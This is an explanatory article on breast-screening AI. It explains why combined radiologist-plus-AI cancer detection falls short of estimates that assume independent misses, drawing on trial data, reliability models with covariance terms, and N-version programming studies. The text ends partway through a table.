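# Why combined reader-plus-AI sensitivity falls short of independent-detection estimates

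## What an AI reading aid is meant to add to a human reader

Detection AI is software that marks places on a medical image where a lesion, an area of abnormal tissue, may be. A clinician called the reader, usually a radiologist, interprets the same image and decides what happens to the patient. The software is meant to catch lesions the reader would overlook. To predict how many lesions the two will find together, analysts commonly assume that reader and AI miss lesions independently. Readers who work with AI tend to find fewer than that assumption implies. Most of the evidence on this gap comes from breast screening, in which programmes X-ray women without symptoms at regular intervals to find cancers early.

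*ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations for the European Society of Breast Imaging, reproduces the images of one such woman, aged 66. The readers of her screening mammogram (a breast X-ray) did not recall her for further tests. Four months later she found a lump. The lump was unrelated to cancer, but it led to a new mammogram and a biopsy, which revealed a 6 mm invasive cancer. When researchers ran an AI system on the original screening images, it outlined a spiky-edged mass in the same place as the cancer.

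Nobody can know whether that outline would have changed the outcome, because no reader saw it at the time. Another case in *ESR Essentials* gives more direct evidence. Fourteen radiologists read the mammograms of a 71-year-old woman with invasive cancer. Four recalled her when they read unaided. When they had an AI system's outlines and suspicion scores, eleven recalled her and three still did not.

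### Seeing a lesion and judging it

A reader has to notice that a spot on the image may be abnormal (detection) and then decide what it is (classification). Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, distinguish errors of perception, in which the reader never notices the lesion, from cognitive errors, in which the reader sees it but draws the wrong conclusion. They report that cognitive errors are more common and make up as much as 74% of diagnostic mistakes in some kinds of imaging.

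Detection AI is meant to help the reader notice possible abnormalities. Early systems, from before deep learning (methods that learn what to look for directly from large collections of images), were called computer-aided detection, or CAD, and have been on sale for mammography since 1998. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on the risks and benefits of such tools, describes software that marks areas of interest and a reader who classifies them and decides whether to recall the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration makes a similar distinction. Its guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), covers devices that "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct attention to" parts of an image, and leaves software for diagnosis or triage to separate device classes.

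Many current systems attach a score to each mark to indicate roughly how suspicious the spot is. Still, a mark helps most when the reader has not seen the lesion. If the reader has already looked at the spot and judged it harmless, the mark is a second opinion that the reader can reject.

### Counting what readers and AI find

Sensitivity is the share of real cancers that a reader, an AI or the two together detect. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they correctly do not recall. Screening needs both to be high, because few of the women who attend have cancer. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, where readers recalled about 42 women in every 1,000 and found cancer in about 6. If specificity fell by one percentage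 point, about ten more healthy women in every 1,000 would be recalled, more than the number found to have cancer. Recalling every woman with a mark on her images would soon give the clinic more patients than it could handle.

AI can also help a reader avoid recalling healthy women. *ESR Essentials* includes the case of a 62-year-old woman without cancer whom 12 of 14 radiologists recalled without AI and 7 recalled with it.

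Cancers that readers miss come to light only later, so screening programmes track interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The 66-year-old's cancer was one of these. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. There were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women after standard double reading, the European practice of having two readers assess each mammogram. Double reading had a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5%. For the German programme, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives a detection rate of 69.9 to 71.7%, also with two readers.

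Measured sensitivity depends heavily on the length of follow-up. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, followed women in two London screening centres for 39 months and counted as misses both the interval cancers and the cancers that readers found at the next screening round, three years on. On that count, ordinary double reading had a sensitivity of 48.0%. Some of the later cancers were probably invisible or absent at the first screen, so this figure does not show that London readers are much worse than Swedish ones. A reader's sensitivity and an AI's sensitivity can therefore go into the same calculation only if both refer to the same cancers over the same period.

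No reading aid can detect a cancer that left no trace on the image. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that, in retrospective studies, about 20 to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the preceding mammogram. AI seems able to detect a fair number of interval cancers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, Google's system detected 25% of the interval cancers when it ran alone.

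Standalone sensitivity is the share of cancers the software detects with no human involved. It depends on where the maker or the clinic sets the threshold for a mark. A lower threshold catches more cancers but puts more marks on healthy tissue. Alberdi and colleagues recount that studies credited one widely sold CAD system of around 2000 with a sensitivity of up to 90%, but in one study it also placed about two false marks per case. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled nine studies of deep-learning systems and found a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. The higher sensitivity of the older software does not mean it was better, because it marked far more freely and the studies did not all count the same cancers.

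An AI's measured sensitivity also depends on what counts as a hit. For Alberdi and colleagues, a CAD system must mark the location of a cancer to be scored as correct, though it may also mark other places. Looser rules give credit to an AI that rates a whole examination as suspicious for the wrong reason, even though a reader who looks where it points will find no cancer there.

### Four ways of using the AI

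The same software can enter the reading at different moments.

In concurrent reading, the AI's marks are on the screen from the start. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of how screening programmes build AI into their work, calls this a concurrent overlay and describes it as typical of the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The reader still makes the whole decision, but the AI's marks are visible before they have formed any judgement and can influence where they look.

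In sequential reading, the reader looks at the images and reaches a view, then turns on the software's marks, checks for anything overlooked and revises the decision if needed. Most early CAD systems worked like this. PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, used a more selective version called the "safety net". If the radiologist reads an examination as unsuspicious but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert then outlines the suspected region, and the radiologist has to accept or reject the suggestion.

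Among the 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with this software, the alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts. Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 541 were eventually recalled and 204 had cancer, about one in eight of the cancers found among all 260,739 women. The alert probably prevented fewer than 204 missed cancers, because two radiologists read every examination and the other one would have caught some of these cancers anyway.

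A screening programme can also use the AI as a separate second reader, replacing one of the two humans in double reading. When the human and the AI disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where the final decision is made by humans. Some centres, including one of the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied, send every proposed recall to arbitration, even when both readers agree. The remaining human reader need not see the AI's output, but the arbitrators see it before they decide.

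A screening programme can add AI to its usual two readers instead of replacing one of them. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report on GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen that did this. The two readers, and arbitrators where necessary, finished their assessments before the AI's results were revealed. Readers then looked again at the cases of women whom only the AI would have recalled.

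In triage, finally, the AI sorts examinations by risk, and the programme uses that ranking to decide how much human attention each one gets. In MASAI, described by Lång and colleagues, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Other schemes go further and let the AI clear the lowest-risk examinations with no human reading. Triage and the use of AI as a second reader are both largely ways of saving labour; Warren and colleagues mention a 30% shortfall of clinical radiologists in the UK.

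These arrangements overlap in practice, which makes it harder to tell whether a reader judged the image independently. MASAI combined triage with sequential marks. Radiologists first viewed the images without marks, then with them if the score was 8 or higher, but they knew the score from the start because it appeared in the worklist and on the monitor. PRAIM withheld its alerts until the radiologist had made a judgement, but it tagged 59% of the examinations in the AI group as "normal" in the worklist, where a radiologist could see the tag before opening the images. A radiologist who saw the tag first already knew the AI's assessment, even if no mark ever appeared.

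In concurrent reading, readers always see the AI's output before they make a judgement, and in triage they do so whenever the score or tag is visible. Sequential reading withholds the marks until after the first judgement, though readers may still see a score before then. The AI has no effect on the first judgement only if its results stay hidden until the readers have committed to a decision, as in GEMINI. The FDA guidance lists the timing of the marks, along with their number, size and shape, among the factors that can affect clinicians' performance with a device.

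### How many will the two find together?

Suppose a reader working alone finds 80% of cancers and an AI running alone finds 85%, which is higher than the pooled figure above. What share of cancers will the two find together?

If a reader finds the cancer in 80 of 100 women who have it, an AI aid can raise that count only through its marks on the 20 the reader missed. Its marks on the other 80 add nothing, however good they are, because the reader would have recalled those women anyway. Alberdi and colleagues likewise argue that, for CAD, the average failure rates of reader and software matter less than how often both fail on the same case.

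The AI's standalone sensitivity of 85% is an average over all 100 cancers. The 20 that the trained reader missed are not a typical sample of those cancers, so the AI's sensitivity on them could differ. If it were also 85%, as full independence assumes, the AI would mark 17 of the 20. The reader and AI together would then find 97 of the 100 cancers, provided that the reader acted on every correct mark and still found the original 80.

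The AI can be worth using even if it marks fewer than 17 of the 20 cancers the reader would miss alone. If it marked only 8 and the reader acted on those, the pair would find 88, and eight women would have their cancers found at screening instead of later. Sensitivity improves whenever the AI marks a cancer the reader would have missed and the reader acts on the mark. The independence estimate is a benchmark for how large that improvement could be.

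GEMINI illustrates the gain from an AI reading aid in a working clinic. Routine double reading found 106 cancers among 10,889 women. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled. After another look, the readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Counting these cancers requires no assumption that the readers and the AI detect cancers independently. Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration, where readers discussed their images and decided against recall. In those cases, the AI's flag prompted readers to reconsider images they had already examined closely.

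## How the expected combined sensitivity is calculated

### Multiplying the miss rates

The 97 cancers in the example above come from a short formula. Let Sh be the reader's unaided sensitivity and Sm the AI's standalone sensitivity (h for human, m for machine). The reader misses a share 1 − Sh of the cancers and the AI misses a share 1 − Sm. If a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, the share that both miss is the product of the two miss rates. The pair finds the rest:

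combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Sh)(1 − Sm)

If the reader's sensitivity (Sh) is 0.80 and the AI's (Sm) is 0.85, their miss rates are 0.20 and 0.15. The product of the miss rates is 0.03, so the independent-detection estimate of combined sensitivity is 0.97.

Epidemiologists apply the same rule to any pair of tests when they count a patient as positive if either test is positive. Ausvet's *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*, an online calculator, requires that each test have the same sensitivity whatever the result of the other. That is often reasonable for two laboratory tests, since one cannot influence the other, but the AI's marks can influence a reader.

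The rule also increases false alarms, because the specificities multiply too. Suppose a reader has a specificity of 96% and an AI has 92%, close to the pooled figure for deep-learning systems. If every mark led to a recall and false alarms were also independent, combined specificity would fall to 88%. The clinic would recall about 12 in every 100 healthy women instead of 4. No clinic could cope with that, so the 97% sensitivity estimate applies in practice only to a reader who rejects nearly all the false marks and none of the correct ones.

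### The range of possible results

The number of cancers the reader and the AI find together depends on how many misses they share, which can't be determined from their individual sensitivities alone. Of 100 cancers, the reader misses 20 and the AI misses 15, so they can share anywhere from 0 to 15 misses.

| Shared misses | Both find | Only the reader finds | Only the AI finds | The pair finds |
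|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 15 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 (independence) | 68 | 12 | 17 | 97 |
| 15 | 80 | 0 | 5 | 85 |

If the AI misses only cancers that the reader also misses, the combined sensitivity is 0.85, the same as the AI alone. If the AI and the reader never miss the same cancer, it is 1.00.

The same calculation can start from the reader. Let q be the AI's sensitivity on the cancers the reader missed. Then

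combined sensitivity = Sh + (1 − Sh) × q

Independence means that q equals Sm, here 0.85. But with the same two sensitivities, q could be as low as 0.25 (5 of the reader's 20 misses) or as high as 1.00 (all 20). Even an accurate standalone sensitivity from the manufacturer therefore gives a clinic rather little information about what the software will add.

### What the estimate takes for granted

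Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed a reader using CAD in the way engineers analyse a system with a backup component. In their model either the reader or the software can notice a suspicious feature, but only the reader judges it. Let M be the chance that the software fails to mark the cancer, H the chance that the reader fails to notice it, and C the chance that the reader misjudges a feature that one of them has picked out. If these failures are independent, the pair misses a share

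M × H + C × (1 − M × H)

The simple formula omits C, so it treats every cancer the reader misses as one the reader never noticed. Suppose instead that half of the reader's 20 misses were misjudgements, and that an AI mark would not change the reader's mind about them. Then H is 0.10, C is about 0.11, and the pair misses about 12% of cancers. Combined sensitivity is 88%, so the AI adds about 8 points instead of the 17 that the simple formula predicts. The AI's sensitivity is unchanged, and its misses are still independent of the reader's failures to notice.

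The estimate of 97% needs all of the following to hold:

- The reader and the AI miss cancers independently of each other.
- The reader performs as well with the AI as without it.
- The reader acts on every correct mark.

Strigini and colleagues doubted each of these assumptions. They did not expect the reader's and the tool's failures to be independent, so they wrote the share of cases that both miss as M × H plus a covariance, which is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both. They thought it unclear whether readers perform the same with the tool as without it. They also asked whether a reader judges a feature the same way when the tool has already marked it.

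Their alternative starts from how often the reader misses cancers that the AI marked and cancers that it left unmarked:

miss rate of the pair = Sm × (miss rate on marked cancers) + (1 − Sm) × (miss rate on unmarked cancers)

This equation holds however the reader behaves. The independent-detection estimate is the special case in which the reader misses none of the marked cancers and 20% of the unmarked ones: 0.85 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. The zero is correct only if the reader acts on every correct mark. The 0.20 is the reader's average miss rate when working alone. It applies to unmarked cancers only if they are no harder to detect than the rest and the reader searches for them as carefully as when working alone.

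Strigini and colleagues worked through an invented example using orders of magnitude they considered realistic. Readers miss 14% of marked cancers in easy cases and 40% in difficult ones. If one case in ten is difficult, these readers would miss about 17% of cancers even with software that marked every one. The equation is hard to use in practice because both miss rates have to come from readers working with the AI, and an analyst who already has those data has little need for a forecast.

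### Counting the overlap in the same cases

The overlap estimate avoids assuming independence. Readers assess a set of mammograms unaided, the AI runs alone on the same mammograms, and the analyst counts the cancers that at least one of them found. The actual number of shared misses then replaces the three in the table. Researchers often save work by running the AI only on the cancers that readers missed, which gives q directly.

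The analyst still has to make the other two assumptions. The readers in such data never saw the AI's output, so the analyst assumes that they would have found the same cancers if they had. The analyst also counts as found every cancer that only the AI marked, although no reader has reviewed that mark and decided whether to act on it.

Dropping the independence assumption can by itself change the estimate a lot. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the British study of Google's system, has enough data to calculate combined sensitivity with and without that assumption. Over 39 months of follow-up, the first reader had a sensitivity of 43.7% and the AI 54.1%. Multiplying their miss rates gives a combined miss rate of 26%, or a sensitivity of 74%. When the researchers paired the first reader's recorded decisions with the AI's, they counted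 10.2 detected cancers per 1,000 women, out of roughly 17 per 1,000 eventually found, which is a sensitivity of about 59%. The AI therefore flagged only around 27% of the cancers the first reader had missed, half its rate for all cancers. Many of the cancers the first reader missed were hard for anyone to see on the images, and some may not have been there yet.

In Danish screening data, the independent-detection estimate is higher than is arithmetically possible. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 2,033 cancers. Screening found about 1,476 of them, and about 557 appeared later as interval cancers. First readers flagged 1,252 of the screen-detected cancers and 39 of the interval cancers. An AI set to the same specificity flagged 1,156 and 117. Each had a sensitivity of about 63%, so the formula gives 86% for the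 two together. Even if together they flagged every screen-detected cancer, and no interval cancer was flagged by both, they would reach only 1,632 cancers, or 80%.

A sensitivity based on counted cancers is also too high if nobody follows the women up, because the total then omits cancers that both the reader and the AI missed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports a sensitivity of 91.3% for ordinary double reading, or 105 of 115 cancers. The 115 are those 105 plus ten that only the AI detected, so double reading plus AI has a sensitivity of 100% by construction.

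### Projections for early CAD

Most published projections are overlap estimates. Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, collected 1,083 cancers found through screening at 13 facilities and obtained the previous mammogram for 427 of them. Knowing where to look, radiologists could see the cancer on 286 of the 427. Panels who read them blind judged that 115 warranted recall. The CAD system correctly marked 89 of the 115, or 77%.

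Burhenne and colleagues calculated the radiologists' sensitivity as 79%, from 427 detected cancers and 115 misses. They concluded that CAD could cut the miss rate by 77%, which would raise sensitivity to about 95%. Because they ran the software on actual misses, they did not assume independence, but they did assume that radiologists would have acted on all 89 marks and otherwise read as before. The calculation also leaves out the 171 cancers that were visible in hindsight but that the panels would not have recalled, which makes the result more favorable.

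They added that the gain need not increase recalls. Fourteen radiologists had recalled 8.3% of women before the CAD system was installed and 7.6% afterwards, not a significant change. This is weaker support than it looks, because the recall rates come from radiologists using CAD, while the 77% comes from software running alone. The recall rate would also have stayed flat if the radiologists had dismissed nearly every mark, including the correct ones.

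According to the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, Per Skaane of Ullevål University Hospital in Oslo presented a projection in 2008 of how much computer-aided detection (CAD) would add to a programme that already used two readers. It drew on the Oslo II study, in which 23,929 women had film or digital mammograms. Double reading had found 103 of the cancers in the analysis, and 104 more appeared later, either between screens or at the next round. On review, Skaane's team judged that 29 of the later cancers had been visible and actionable on the original mammograms. CAD marked 26 of them. Adding these 26 to the 103 gives the projected 25% rise in the detection rate, from 0.43% to 0.54% of women screened.

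Skaane's projection assumes that readers act correctly on the marks, and the study did not examine how many extra recalls the false marks would cause. The projected sensitivity also depends on which cancers go into the total, although the same 26 cancers account for the gain in each case. CAD raises sensitivity from 78% to 98% if only the 29 visible cancers count as misses, and from 50% to 62% if all 104 later cancers count.

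These projections also depend on how readily the software marks findings. *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reported that CAD could pick up 71% of missed cancers. By contrast, when Jaime Melendez and colleagues in Nijmegen allowed their software to flag only 2% of women, the best version found 10.5% of 266 cancers that double reading had missed, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Standalone mammo CAD uncovers screening misses* (2013). The study covered only masses and distortions of the breast tissue, and left out the tiny calcium deposits that CAD detects best. Still, a 2% limit is much closer to what a busy programme could review.

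### Running current AI on interval cancers

Research groups now run deep-learning systems on the last negative mammogram of women who later had an interval cancer. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* (2025) describes a study by Manisha Bahl and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital. In women screened with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, the AI marked the correct location of 73 of 224 interval cancers (32.6%). The projection that AI could reduce interval cancers by up to a third is based on this result.

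Bahl's team also ran the AI on 334 cancers that readers had found at screening, and it marked 84.4% correctly. If its detections were independent of the readers', it would be expected to mark about 189 of the 224 interval cancers, more than twice the 73 it did mark. Even 73 is an upper bound on the additional cancers it could have helped detect in these women at this threshold, because reaching it would require a radiologist who had judged the mammogram negative to recall the woman in all 73 cases. Bahl said that the real effect would depend on how radiologists take up the tool.

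The team counted only marks on the exact site of the cancer. Studies that count any suspicious score as a hit get higher numbers, some of which are hard to interpret. In *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), Tiffany Yu and colleagues at UCLA found 148 interval cancers among 184,935 American mammograms and ran an AI on the negative screens that preceded them. The AI flagged 76% of those screens, and the researchers estimated that AI could reduce interval cancers by 30%, according to UCLA Health's *AI could help improve early detection of interval breast cancers* (2025). The AI also flagged 69% of the screens on which the cancer was invisible even in hindsight, but in that group it marked the cancer's site only 22% of the time.

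Other studies show the same gap. In the British study, Google's system flagged 25% of interval cancers but marked the exact lesion in only 58% of those, or about 15% of all interval cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the AI marked the right place in 16 of 46 cases and a wrong place in another 11.

The threshold matters as much as it did for CAD. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, summarises Lång's 2021 analysis of 429 Swedish interval cancers. With the highest of ten risk scores as the cut-off, the projected reduction in interval cancers was 19.3%. It fell to 11.2% at a threshold that would recall 4% of women and to 4.7% at one that would recall 1%. A programme can achieve the larger reductions only if the AI flags many more women than the programme could recall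 and readers then pick out the right ones.

*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme with double reading. Thirty of them (25%) had an AI score of at least 50 out of 100, compared with about 13% of women without cancer. In more than half of those 30 cases, readers had discussed the mammogram at a consensus conference at the time, and the woman had still left screening without a cancer diagnosis. About 11% of all the interval cancers had a high score and had not been discussed. A projection that counts all 30 as avoidable assumes that the AI score would have changed the decision even in cases that two or more radiologists had already discussed.

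Published estimates disagree. UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms* describes a review, led by the same UCLA group, in which the share of interval cancers that AI could identify ranged from about 5% to 78%. The reviewers describe these figures as potential detection and say they do not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. In the MASAI trial, where readers had AI support in live screening, the interval cancer rate was about 12% lower than with standard double reading.

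### Simulating AI as the second reader

For programmes with two readers, it is often more relevant to estimate what would happen if AI replaced one of them. Researchers can simulate this from old records by keeping the first reader's decision and substituting the AI's for the second reader's. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* did so on 275,900 mammograms and found that the human-AI pair was at least non-inferior to two humans (not worse by more than a preset margin) and cut the reading workload by 30 to 45%.

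In the British study, replacing the second reader with AI raised the detection rate by 17.7%, from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women. The human-AI pair found 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that they had found. These figures are from before arbitration, so a cancer counts as found if either the first reader or the AI flagged it. The researchers say they did not assess how readers interact with the AI.

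Warren and colleagues added real arbitrators to the simulation. They used women from two of the same screening services and had 22 readers, working in pairs, decide the cases that needed arbitration. Before arbitration, sensitivity was 65.4% for the first reader plus AI and 55.7% for two human readers. Afterward, it was 49.2% and 48.0%. The lead shrank from almost ten points to about one because the arbitrators rejected many of the cancers that only the AI had flagged. Arbitration also removed most of the false alarms, as intended, and both arms lost some sensitivity as a result. Warren and colleagues no longer had to assume that readers act on every correct mark, but they still relied on first readers' decisions made years earlier without AI.

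De Vries and colleagues combined live and simulated reading in GEMINI, the Aberdeen study, to compare 17 ways of using the same AI. Their main arrangement would have found 10.4% more cancers than routine double reading, with up to 31% fewer human reads. The extra cancers are the 11 found in the live part of the study, so that gain doesn't depend on assumptions about how readers respond to correct AI marks. The reduction in reads comes from a simulation in which the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first reader not to recall. On the recorded decisions, this would have missed no additional cancers, but the first readers in the study knew that a colleague would also read every examination. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation cannot fully capture changes in people's behaviour and implicitly assumes that readers perform the same when their workload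 changes.

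## Lesions that both reader and AI find hard to see

In the study of 115,973 British mammograms, Google's AI flagged about 27% of the cancers that the first reader had missed, compared with 54% of all cancers. The first readers had made their decisions years earlier without AI, so neither could have influenced the other.

Reader and AI probably miss some of the same cancers because they work from the same image. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* lists the main causes of undetected cancers: mammography is less sensitive in dense breasts, some cancers grow in patterns that leave only subtle signs, some grow fast enough to appear between screens, and readers make errors. A second look at the image, by a person or software, mainly helps with reading errors.

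Some cancers show no visible sign at screening. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports that when radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers, they could see no sign of 19 (41%). Doctors had diagnosed 17 of these 19 more than a year after the screen, so many had probably grown in the meantime. Any study with long follow-up counts such cancers as misses for both reader and AI. The AI did do better than the radiologists on a few cancers, since about six of its 16 correctly placed marks were on cancers that the radiologists judged invisible or too vague to act on.

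AI also has difficulty detecting small cancers and cancers in dense breasts. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2024 review, describes 9,581 examinations in which an AI missed 7 of 68 cancers, even though its threshold was low enough to flag nearly half of the examinations. Three of the seven were no larger than 7 mm, and six were in dense breasts. But those six also looked like masses with spiky edges, a sign radiologists know well, so the AI does not miss only the cancers that readers miss.

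### Difficulty that varies from case to case

Suppose that 20 of the 100 cancers in the earlier example are hard to see and 80 are easy. Of the 20 cancers the reader misses, 16 are hard and 4 are easy. Of the 15 the AI misses, 11 are hard and 4 are easy. Within each group, the reader and the AI miss cancers independently.

On average, the reader and the AI share 8.8 misses among the hard cancers (16 × 11 / 20) and 0.2 among the easy ones. That makes 9 shared misses instead of 3, so the AI marks 11 of the reader's 20 misses instead of 17. The reader and the AI each miss as many cancers as before, but most of their misses now fall among the same 20 women.

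The covariance term in the model of Strigini and colleagues, which they call "parallel detection", captures this effect:

P(both miss) = M × H + cov(m, h)

M and H are again the average miss rates of the software and the reader, and m and h are their chances of missing a particular cancer. The covariance is the average, over all cancers, of (m − M) × (h − H).

In the example, the hard cancers contribute 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.15) × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.048. The easy ones contribute 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.15) × (0.05 − 0.20) = 0.012. Adding the total of 0.060 to the independent 0.030 gives 0.090, the same 9 shared misses per 100 cancers. (The example treats every miss by the reader as a failure to notice, as the simple formula does.)

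The model assumes that on any given case the software's result does not change the reader's chance of noticing the cancer, so all the dependence between reader and software comes from the mix of cases. If readers also search differently when they can see the software's marks, combined sensitivity falls further than the covariance alone would predict.

The covariance can also be negative, which would mean that the software is strongest where the reader is weakest. Strigini and colleagues pointed out that a tool especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful even if it did much worse on the others. In their invented example, the software misses 7% of easy cases and 41% of difficult ones, one case in ten is difficult, and reader and software together miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cases to a tenth of their previous rate lowers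 the combined figure only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%, even though those cases are much rarer. A developer who wants to help readers should therefore focus more on sensitivity to difficult cancers than on average sensitivity.

They were less confident about estimating the covariance. H is hard to measure because readers do not notice and judge a feature in separate steps that someone could record. In practice, analysts use the reader's final decisions instead.

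### Programs written apart that fail together

Strigini and colleagues' model comes from research on software reliability. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, two of them will almost never be wrong on the same input.

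A reader and an AI probably don't miss lesions independently, for a reason that Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. An input's difficulty is the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise they fail together more often than independence predicts, and the excess equals the variance of the difficulty across inputs.

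They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. One condition is picked at random before both coins are tossed. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. They actually do so 26% of the time, because they share the condition. The excess can be large when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical cases, a majority vote of five programs reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas assuming independence gave a reduction of more than 100,000-fold.

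A year later, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide whether radar echoes came from a threatening missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

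Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two cases. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 cases with two or more failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Several programmers had made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 180 degrees or zero, and more than one program checked for only one of these angles.

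Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make the same errors. They cautioned that their result concerned one short program and showed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it fails.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They counted 429 joint failures, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently, and traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Every agent had worked from that specification, much as reader and AI work from one image. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131.

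The analogy with medicine is imperfect because a radiologist and a neural network are not drawn from one population. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs drawn from a single population of programmers, for which the covariance is a variance and cannot be negative. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to programs developed by different methods and finds that such diversity makes joint failures less likely. Whether people and software differ enough in how they fail has to be measured. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) apply these software precedents to doctors and language models, and they want hospitals to measure this difference before adopting a tool.

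### What a correlation of 0.4 costs

The size of a covariance depends on the miss rates, which makes it awkward to compare between studies. Analysts usually convert it to a correlation by dividing by the standard deviations of the two outcomes:

correlation = (shared misses − M × H) / √[M(1 − M) × H(1 − H)]

For a reader who finds 80% of cancers and an AI that finds 85%, the square root is 0.143. With a correlation of 0.4, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.143 = 0.057, and shared misses rise from 3.0% to 8.7% of cancers. (The example with 20 hard cancers has a correlation of 0.42.)

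| Correlation between misses | Shared misses | Combined sensitivity | Share of the reader's misses that the AI marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 97% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 5.9% | 94% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 8.7% | 91% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 11.6% | 88% | 42% |
| 0.84 (the maximum) | 15.0% | 85% | 25% |

The correlation cannot reach 1 here because the reader misses more cancers than the AI does. At a correlation of 0.4, the AI adds 11 points to the reader's 80% sensitivity, about two thirds of the 17 points it would add if their misses were independent. Both figures assume that the reader acts on every correct mark.

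The British figures at the start of this section, together with the first reader's sensitivity of 43.7%, imply a correlation between misses of about 0.6 rather than 0.4. The study's 39 months of follow-up probably raise the 0.6 figure. The correlation would be lower for the same reader and AI if the study counted only cancers visible on the mammogram.

### Correlated scores

More evidence comes from a study led by FDA researchers, *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which compared radiologists' assessments with AI suspicion scores in three sets of mammograms. The Emory set, from Atlanta, has 119 images with cancer and 271 without, and its radiologists used the standard reporting categories. The Karolinska set, from Stockholm, includes 873 women with cancer and 7,850 without, but records only whether each radiologist recalled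 the woman. For the Radboud set, 12 Dutch radiologists rated the mammograms of 150 women, half of them with cancer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The study used the ratings of one of these radiologists, who was of about median ability.

The correlation between reader and AI scores differs from the correlation between their misses. Score correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores move together across all cancers, from the obvious to the barely visible, while shared misses depend only on the cancers that both score below their thresholds. One of the study's statistical models, which assumes that the scores follow a two-dimensional bell curve once suitably rescaled, can convert between the two. The last two columns below apply that model to a reader with 80% sensitivity and an AI with 85%.

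| Dataset | Score correlation, cancers | Score correlation, healthy cases | Implied correlation between misses | Implied combined sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 94% |
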